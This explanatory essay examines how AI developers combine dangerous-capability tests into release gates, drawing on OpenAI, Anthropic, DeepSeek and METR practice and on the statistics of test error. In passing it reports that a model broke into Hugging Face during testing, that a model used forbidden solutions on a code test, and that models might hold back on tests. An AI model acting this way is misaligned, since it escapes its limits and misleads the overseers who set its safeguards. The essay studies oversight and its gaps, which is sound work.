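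An AI gate could run into the same trouble once models saturate one of its tests. If a developer kept Cybench in an any-crossing rule, every new frontier model would cross its trigger, and the other tests would no longer affect the verdict. The developer could replace the test or publish every score beside the verdict, as the EU did with its maps. Removing a test is riskier, because the capability it measures may still be dangerous when every model has it, just as mercury is still poisonous when it is widespread.

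The incentive to monitor less is more serious for AI, because the developer often chooses and runs its own tests. Under an any-crossing rule, it can improve its chances of a quick release by running fewer tests. So the rule has to list the required tests and treat a missing result as a crossing.

### Rules across dangers and rules within one

AI developers already use something close to an any-crossing rule across different dangers, as OpenAI did when it judged GPT-5.3-Codex separately on different dangers. They publish much less about how they combine several tests of a single danger.

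Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025 and included in METR's comparison, is an example. It defines separate "critical capability levels" for each danger, including biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Google DeepMind checks for them with early-warning evaluations, each with an alert threshold below the critical level. The gap is meant to ensure that the alert comes before a later version of the model can reach the critical level unnoticed. In 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

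Google DeepMind first screens models against an alert threshold fixed in advance, then looks more closely at those that reach it. Its framework contains no formula for deciding from several test results whether a model has reached the critical level, so the company relies on judgement for that decision.

DeepSeek similarly separates the dangers in a policy released on 3 December 2026, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company places a model in one of three tiers for each danger instead of using an overall benchmark ranking. The tiers depend on how the model compares with existing models. The conditions below come from 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

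| Tier | Level of the new model in that danger | Condition for publishing its weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, mitigations that preferably still work after release, tests without guardrails and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis leaves a documented safety margin |

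The weights are a single file that anyone can use for any purpose, so the worst of the four tiers in effect decides whether DeepSeek can publish them. A model at L3 in cyber and L1 in the other three areas must still meet the L3 condition. DeepSeek assesses access through its website and API separately because it can keep its own filters in place there.

The policy is less mechanical within a single danger, and press accounts describe no formula for turning several cyber tests into one tier. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek also considers a model's tendencies, the resources it can use and the setting in which it runs. On this view, a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so is a different case from one that is inclined to deceive. DeepSeek is quoted in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, on the Bulgarian news site Actualno,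 as saying that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The ethics committee that approves releases in the upper two tiers has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's teams, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that it may invite outside experts.

The tiers also shift as other companies release stronger models. A model in L2 today could drop to L1 a few months later even if its abilities haven't changed. This is defensible if the aim is to limit how much danger each release adds to what already exists. However, it does not stop developers from matching each other's models one after another, with no single release adding much danger.

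The policy's status is uncertain. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported on 4 December, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, a day after it went up.

### What 166 experts agreed on

The broadest evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which is linked to the OECD. The researchers invited 379 people in September and October 2024, most from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 gave their views on up to 98 statements.

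They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, based on metrics such as capabilities, training compute, estimated harm and the setting in which people use a system. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce. Most rejected training compute as the sole basis for judging a risk unacceptable. They did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds or how many tiers to have, and some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool.

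This supports using more than one kind of evidence, but it does not endorse any rule in the table of five models. The experts mostly had in mind different thresholds for different purposes, such as one that prompts closer scrutiny and another that pauses development. Someone could agree with this and still want a single test to decide whether a model has dangerous cyber capabilities. Schuett and colleagues also warn that a questionnaire about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are desirable.

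### Fixing the rule before the test

Using several indicators gives a developer more choices, which it can exploit if it wants to release a model. An any-crossing rule or an equal-weight average would block model A, which scored 95 on exploits. The developer could release it by adopting the two-of-three rule, counting the takeover test twice or switching to a geometric mean, each of which is defensible. If the developer chooses the rule after seeing the scores, the rule barely limits its decision.

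Supporters reply that the company should settle every choice before testing. Drug regulators expect the same of trial sponsors, who have to name their main endpoints and method of analysis before they see the results. For a capability gate, the plan would have to specify the tests, the trigger scores, any weights and the rule for combining the results. It would also have to fix the elicitation, including the number of attempts and the computing budget. The plan should also specify how to count a model's refusals to answer.

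In *EnterpriseVal*, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) propose a gate of this kind for companies deciding whether to adopt an AI system for a particular job. They complain that internal teams often set thresholds after the fact. In their procedure, the company sets the thresholds first and freezes the whole system under test, including the prompts, the tools and the people who review its output. If anything changes later, the company must test again. It may also combine the measurements into an index, but only to rank systems that have already passed the gate.

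Ali and colleagues tried parts of the approach at a global bank. When the best model drafted credit memos, 88% of the source passages it cited were relevant to the text, above the 70% threshold, and 1.6% of its sentences were unsupported, below the 5% limit. The pilot measured the quality of office work, so it is not evidence about dangerous capabilities, and a bank has less reason than an AI developer to want a low score.

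Their procedure also has the evaluators revise the grading instructions and grade again if the human graders disagree too much. That improves the measurement, but a developer could use the same step to regrade an inconvenient result. For a safety gate, someone without a stake in the release would have to approve the revision, preferably without knowing whether it would raise or lower the score.

A company can also defeat the purpose of committing to a rule in advance by running the tests informally and publishing its rule only after seeing the scores. An outside body can prevent this by fixing the rule before the model finishes training and keeping some of the test questions secret. When a test turns out to be faulty, the developer can correct the rule for the next model. For the current model, it should either repeat the test under the original conditions or count the result as crossing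 the threshold.

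## The case for judging all the evidence together

A rule fixed in advance works only if its tests can still measure what a new model can do. Companies write policies to last for years, but a new model can master a test within months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved nearly every challenge in Cybench at least once in thirty attempts, and 66% of CyberGym's tasks on a single attempt. Anthropic concluded in the model's system card that its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. A rule based on those tests would have needed rewriting.

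Some people would therefore let decision-makers judge all the evidence together, so that they could give less weight to a test that is no longer informative. The decision-makers could also use evidence that has no natural trigger score, such as an expert's opinion of a plan the model wrote.

The quality of tests also varies, as Anthropic's biology results for Opus 4.6 show. In one trial, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those helped by Opus 4.6 scored 0.52 on average, and those helped by Opus 4.5 scored 0.61. The lower score may not mean the newer model is weaker, because its group had three days instead of four. On six automated tasks in computational biology, Opus 4.6 crossed the lower trigger score every time, which no earlier Anthropic model had done. It scored 60% on a set of creative biology questions, where biologists had scored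 14% on a subset, but Anthropic could not say what score would be dangerous. More than a dozen experts who probed the model for dangerous help found it fast and broad, but also overconfident and prone to inventing citations.

A rule triggered by crossing any one threshold would have required stronger safeguards because of the six automated tasks. Anthropic judged the model to be below its next biological threshold, mainly because the protocols in the virus trial still contained 6.6 critical errors on average. It admitted that the conclusion was less clear than it would have liked. Someone had to decide whether a flawed trial with real people was better evidence than a clean test without them, and using a formula would only have meant making that decision earlier.

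OpenAI has made a similar argument about alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI finds fixed tests useful for comparing generations of models, but that they cover only known problems and that models can recognise them. The company considers fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits more convincing together than any one of them alone.

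### OpenAI's process, step by step

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, combines preset scores with judgement. The company tracks a danger only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and if the company can measure the capability behind it. OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, some of which no test can measure directly. For example, a model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

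Before release, every model that could plausibly reach a threshold goes through a set of automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", OpenAI's name for a trigger score. Testers use the model's strongest settings, the best available tools and a version that rarely refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Staff collect the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, in a Capabilities Report.

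The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of leaders that advises on each release. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it can order a "deep dive". A deep dive might include attempts by experts to misuse the model, a laboratory study by an outside organisation, or anything else the group requests.

Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether a model has a dangerous capability by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were, rather than by indicative thresholds alone. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group reviewing the evidence may conclude that the model lacks the capability, or it may ask for more evidence.

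When a model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report, which covers the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reads both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises company leaders on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A board committee oversees the leaders' decision.

OpenAI used a version of this process to rate Astra Critical in cybersecurity. After the first warning signs, it gathered more evidence and ran more tests. It then concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The extra work led to a stricter verdict, which is how the process should work when early results are alarming.

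### How the process has changed since April 2025

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on the compute thresholds in the law. The two may also define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator who checks only the legal document would therefore miss part of how OpenAI decides on a release.

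OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August because the document, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. One reason was Astra, and the other was that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring that model, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, which takes about 20% more computing.

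The Hugging Face incident counts against relying on expert judgement, because the people who underestimated the model knew it better than anyone outside the company. But it doesn't show that a fixed rule would have done better, since a rule would have needed a test that revealed what the model could do.

By September, OpenAI wanted written safety arguments before training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for the practice.

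OpenAI's 18 November account describes a safety review each time a model moves to a new stage, from research to use by employees and then to public release. During research, the company relies mostly on monitoring and keeping the model off the internet. As the model gains access to more people and systems, its alignment matters more. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and reach. A capability score helps answer that question, but a model could pass at one stage and fail at the next with the same score.

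### Anthropic's move from thresholds to risk reports

Under earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model's capabilities determined its AI Safety Level, a set of security measures and safeguards. Anthropic used rule-out tests to show that a model did not need the next level. Specialist teams wrote a report on the results, and another internal team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, then made the decision.

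Version 3 of the policy replaced most of this in early 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi explains that Anthropic now has to make a strong argument that its models are safe, instead of assigning levels. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk. When it releases a new model between reports, it describes what has changed. It also publishes a roadmap of planned safeguards, which it treats as goals and can revise.

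The new policy suits a company that expects its tests to become uninformative, because the company can base its argument on whatever evidence is still useful. But thezvi objects that the policy contains no gate before deployment and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong enough. Anthropic's promise not to release potentially unsafe models also now applies only when it is ahead of its competitors. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has defended the change, arguing that the policy still pushes the company to build safeguards and helps people agree on the risks. In thezvi's view, however, the old levels were meant to make Anthropic keep its word when that became expensive, or admit that it had not.

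*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second Risk Report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests were saturated. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks after finding that a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. No test of the model's capabilities would have found that gap, which is a reason to look at more than scores.

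Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release the model generally. A week and a half later, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public instead. All Things How describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time, so a good alignment result was not enough for a general release.

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold and, on thezvi's reading, no gate before deployment, so the company could have released Mythos Preview more widely than it did. A company with discretion can therefore be stricter than its rules require, but the same discretion would let it release the next model widely.

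### The survey that decided the Opus 4.6 case

Anthropic had to use judgement to decide whether Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, because tests could not settle the question. It defined the threshold, called AI R&D-4, as the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Its evidence included several automated tests and a staff survey.

| Indicator | Trigger score | Result for Opus 4.6 |
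|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified | More than half of 45 | 21.24 solved on average, just below |
| Speeding up low-level computer code | 300 times faster | 427 times faster with an experimental set-up |
| Wider set of AI research tasks | Varied by task | Crossed on most, but not on forecasting from time series |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None | 11 thought replacing a researcher unlikely, 5 did not |

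Opus 4.6 scored just below the cutoff on the software problems, an easier checkpoint for work that takes a person two to eight hours, but it passed the cutoff on most of the harder tests. Anthropic decided that most of its automated tests were saturated and no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. Staff also doubted some of the scoring. In two parts of the code test, the model kept using solutions that the instructions forbade.

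The remaining evidence was the survey, in which Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act). It included people who were not heavy users, because the heaviest users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible.

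Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. In summary, it said that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. It had set no trigger score for the survey, but it expected a model above the threshold to get many positive answers from most parts of the company.

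The written comments supported the conclusion better than the count did. Staff found that the model struggled to revise its plans, lost track of large codebases and missed simple solutions. But some had seen it finish a week's work in under a day with a little help. The experimental set-up had also more than doubled its performance on the code test. Estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

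Anthropic called this case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". For a model above AI R&D-4, the policy required security at the level Anthropic already used and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Because the case was tenuous, Anthropic wrote that argument anyway as a precaution, in a Sabotage Risk Report. The survey still determined the official verdict, but a mistaken verdict would have made less difference to the safeguards.

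### METR's review

The section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report relied mainly on the same survey. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion that the risk was very low, though METR agreed with the conclusion.

Its most damaging finding is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Even sixteen such answers would have been consistent with a chance of nearly 50%, which is far too high for a company trying to show that catastrophe is very unlikely.

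The survey's wording may also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Its title referred to the safety level at stake, and staff read in the introduction that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The main question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, who may have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of what they said.

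One of the five never answered the question directly when asked again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as negative, and expected the company to correct this. An accurate summary would have said that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

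METR doubted that a perfect questionnaire would have solved the problem. Its experiments on programmers had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, and staff who have spent little time with a model may be especially bad at guessing what it could do with better tools. It also thought the question's threshold was too high. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without the model fully replacing anyone.

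METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. Anthropic had also shared private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which lowered METR's estimate of the risk. That material would not have been enough alone, and METR would probably have rejected the conclusion without the outside evidence.

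The number of indicators a company lists can be misleading. Anthropic had four kinds of evidence on automated research, but once the tests saturated, its verdict depended almost entirely on sixteen people with the same employer. A company that promises to weigh all the evidence should show how much each part contributes to the verdict and whether the verdict would be the same without it.

Another source of evidence can support a weak decision if its errors have different causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a model is above the threshold. Staff are poor judges, so a survey of them would be reassuring 90% of the time if the model is below the threshold, but also 50% of the time if it is above. A reassuring survey therefore lowers the chance of danger only to 12%. An outside test gives a low score 90% of the time for a safe model and 10% of the time for a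 dangerous one. If its errors are unrelated to the survey's, a low score lowers the chance further, to 1.5%. A second survey of the same staff would have lowered it much less. This example shows why METR could reject the survey as proof and still accept the conclusion.

Some of the outside evidence came too late to inform the decision to release Opus 4.6. Evidence from months of public use is available only after release, and if the model had been dangerous, those months would have exposed people to the harm that the gate was meant to prevent. A developer that wants independent evidence in time has to arrange outside testing before release and give the testers enough time.

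### Discretion under a conflict of interest

The main objection to overall judgement is that the people judging usually work for the company that wants to release the model. Even in good faith, a company that weighs the evidence afresh can nearly always find a reason to trust the reassuring test and doubt the alarming one, whereas a fixed rule can produce a result its author dislikes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, raised this objection about the Opus 4.6 survey in a comment quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He did not expect the model to be dangerous, but he thought that Anthropic was assessing its own work and that its staff were susceptible to groupthink and social pressure.

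A change to the virus trial shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such decisions. Anthropic had originally treated fewer than 4.5 critical errors, out of a possible 18, as an important warning. After more analysis and expert advice, it lowered the figure to 1.8, so a model had to be more helpful to set off the warning. Anthropic said the new figure better matched the obstacles people face in a laboratory. The 6.6 errors with Opus 4.6 were above both figures, so the change made no difference this time. If the result had been 3, the new figure would have turned a warning into a pass, and outsiders would have had little way to tell whether Anthropic had changed it to correct a mistake or to let the model pass.

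In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for better science.

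The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices scored 75% and the median company 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development, and do not make clear who has the final say. Some measure risk against what competitors are doing, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

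These ratings support the complaint that outsiders often cannot predict from a policy what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. This matters more for a company that relies on judgement, because there is no rule to check the decision against. The ratings do not show that companies reach the wrong verdicts, since Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promise rather than what companies do. Their scores also involve judgement and predate Anthropic's version 3. A policy with a rigid test rule and no internal audit could rate just as badly.

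### Written reasons and outside reviewers

Defenders of judgement reply that a company can limit its discretion by writing down its reasons. METR could criticise the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic had published the numbers, including the five awkward answers. If a company released a model because it scored 52 on an index, reviewers would have much less to examine. But a company that is also the judge can write a persuasive case for almost anything, and thezvi doubts that it would ever fail to convince itself when the stakes were high enough.

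Outside review is the usual answer to that doubt. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its Sabotage Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 did not have dangerous goals of its own. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but thought that more analysis would improve the report in places.

These reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of automated research, although it let METR say publicly that the review was under way and made no redactions. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. Reviews can also fail to happen. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could ask for an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not done so.

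A newer idea is placing independent evaluators inside the company. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to give them employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers.

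Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, under terms that set how independent they can be. thezvi quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

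Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that reviewers discover what they have overlooked by talking to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

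What the assessors examine matters as much as their access. The first assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo, for instance, is checking whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice. That may be the more urgent problem after the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI's own staff will still judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold unless the company also commissions an outside test.

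## Whether more indicators reduce random error

METR's outside evidence on Opus 4.6 was valuable because its errors had different causes from those of Anthropic's staff survey. How much a developer gains by adding another test to a gate likewise depends on whether its errors have different causes from those of the existing tests. Any single result depends partly on luck, which may be why two evaluations of Mythos Preview on TLO gave different success rates. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends overlapping tests for this reason. A capable model may fail a test whose designers expected a different approach, and a weaker model may pass one for no obvious reason.

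### A small model of a gate

An invented example shows when extra tests help. It uses the earlier equation for a score:

score = latent capability − elicitation shortfall + random error

The random error follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of scores are within one point of what they would be without the error. The trigger score is 0. A dangerous model has a latent capability of +1, and a safe model has −1. These numbers are chosen for convenience and do not describe any real test.

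Suppose first that testers draw out everything the model can do, so the shortfall is zero. The dangerous model then scores below the trigger only if random error lowers its score by more than one point, which happens 16% of the time. The safe model scores above the trigger equally often, so the gate misses 16% of dangerous models and raises false alarms on 16% of safe ones.

Now suppose the developer averages the scores from n tests. The result depends on r, the correlation between the errors of any two tests. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the sum of the errors is 1 for each test, plus r for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tests. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

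variance of the average = [n + n(n − 1)r] / n² = r + (1 − r)/n

If the errors of four tests are independent, the variance of their average is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The dangerous model is then two standard deviations above the trigger instead of one, so the gate misses it 2.3% of the time.

If r is 0.6, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7, and the gate misses the dangerous model about 12% of the time. The four tests reduce random error only as much as about 1.4 independent tests would. Adding more would hardly help, because only the second term, 0.4/n, shrinks as n grows. Even with a hundred tests, the gate would miss the dangerous model 10% of the time.

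With four independent tests, the any-crossing rule misses a dangerous model only if all four scores are too low, which happens about once in 1,600 cases. But a safe model has four chances to set off the rule by luck, so the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 50%. The all-crossing rule has the opposite problem and misses half the dangerous models.

| Rule | Missed dangers, no shortfall | False alarms, no shortfall | Missed dangers, shortfall of 1.5 on every test |
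|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 16% | 16% | 69% |
| Average of four, independent errors | 2.3% | 2.3% | 84% |
| Average of four, r = 0.6 | 12% | 12% | 72% |
| Any-crossing over four, independent errors | 0.06% | 50% | 23% |
| Any-crossing over four, r = 0.6 | 3% | 35% | 43% |
| All-crossing over four, independent errors | 50% | 0.06% | 99% |

If random error were the only problem and all the tests measured the same skill, averaging their scores would be a good choice, which favours a composite index over separate triggers. A developer who uses a single test can also reduce random error by running it more often, but every run shares the test's flaws, such as software that the model handles unusually badly.

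### When every test understates the model

The last column of the table assumes that every test understates the model by 1.5 points, for instance because the model holds back on all of them. The dangerous model's scores are then centred on −0.5, below the trigger. A single test misses it 69% of the time, and averaging four independent tests raises the miss rate to 84%.

Averaging makes the result worse here because the dangerous model's expected score is half a point below the trigger, so only random error can lift it over. On one test, this happens 31% of the time. Averaging reduces the random error but not the shortfall, so with sixteen independent tests the gate would miss the model 98% of the time.

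In this example, averaging reduces missed dangers as long as the shortfall is less than 1, the distance between the dangerous model and the trigger. If the shortfall were only 0.5, the dangerous model's scores would still be centred above the trigger, and averaging four tests would cut missed dangers from 31% to 16%. A shortfall also lowers the scores of safe models, which makes false alarms rarer, so a developer that looked only at false alarms could think its gate had become more accurate.

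The any-crossing rule misses only 23% of dangerous models in this case, but much of its advantage comes from allowing more false alarms. A developer could make the average just as cautious by lowering its trigger to −1, which a fully elicited safe model would set off half the time. The average would then miss 16% of dangerous models, even with the shortfall.

The any-crossing rule has a real advantage when the shortfall differs between tests. Suppose the model refuses many questions on three tests, which lowers each of those scores by 2 points, but answers everything on the fourth. The average shortfall is 1.5 points, and the more cautious average still misses 16% of dangerous models. The any-crossing rule misses only 9%, because the fourth test can trigger the rule on its own.

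### How large the errors are in practice

METR's time horizons show how uncertain even a well-known measure can be. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in its test suite were long enough to inform that estimate, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

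The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. Time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the interval covers nearly eleven months of progress. If a gate had used a 24-hour trigger, no one could have said with any confidence whether Mythos Preview was above or below it.

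The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was even wider, from 5 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

METR's update of 20 November 2026 adds much longer tasks, which should help with the upper limit, and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

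A confidence interval leaves out some of the error. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one mistake in its statistical method had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It also reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices of statistical method as models completed more of the tasks.

The human completion times are another source of error. METR usually takes them from a few people's successful attempts, and for some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in these times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

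The second figure is much larger because a systematic error affects every task in the same way, so adding tasks does not average it out. If the people METR timed were all slower than a typical expert, every task and every model's horizon would look longer than it is. The doubling time would change little, and it moved by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. That is reassuring for someone tracking the pace of progress, but a gate that triggers at a fixed horizon also depends on an accurate estimate of the horizon itself.

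### When test questions are related

The variance formula also applies to questions within a test. If ten questions concern the same piece of software, a model that misunderstands the software may get all ten wrong, and counting them as ten separate pieces of evidence makes the error bar too narrow. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives as:

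design effect = 1 + r(n − 1)

Here n is the average number of questions in a group, and r is the correlation between results on questions in the same group. Dividing the total number of questions by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision.

METR tries each task six times, but a model tends to get the same result each time. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each mixed task, the correlation between two runs of the same task would be about two-thirds. Six runs would then be worth only about 1.4 independent ones. METR therefore gains more from adding a new task than from repeating an old one.

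The tasks themselves are also related. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and treated the 228 tasks as members of 79 families. In their fullest model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, an error shared by its family and an error of its own. The model also allows for correlation between repeated runs of the same task. METR's original method gives less weight to each task in a large family, so that a group of similar tasks does not dominate the estimate.

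For ordinary benchmarks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. A standard error is the typical size of the random error in an estimate. The method starts with the usual calculation and adds a term for related questions:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (deviation of question i × deviation of question j)

In this formula, n is the total number of questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. A deviation is the score on a question minus the model's average. If a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the error bar widens. If the questions in each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single question.

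Another option is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much the groups differ and adjusts the error accordingly. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), this model and clustered standard errors capture the same correlation if the questions are equally related in every group. If only some groups contain near-duplicates, clustered standard errors reflect this directly, while the mixed-effects model applies one average to every group.

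Both methods need enough data, which is a problem for dangerous-capability tests. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for clustered standard errors. With 11 to 20 groups, a statistical test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. It found that these error bars can fail on small tests even when adjusted for related questions, and it favours a Bayesian method that models the groups explicitly.

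OpenAI's Cyber Range has only fifteen scenarios. If these were a random sample of similar scenarios, an exact 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 80% would run from 52% to 96%. The interval for the previous model's score of 53%, or eight scenarios, would run from 27% to 79%.

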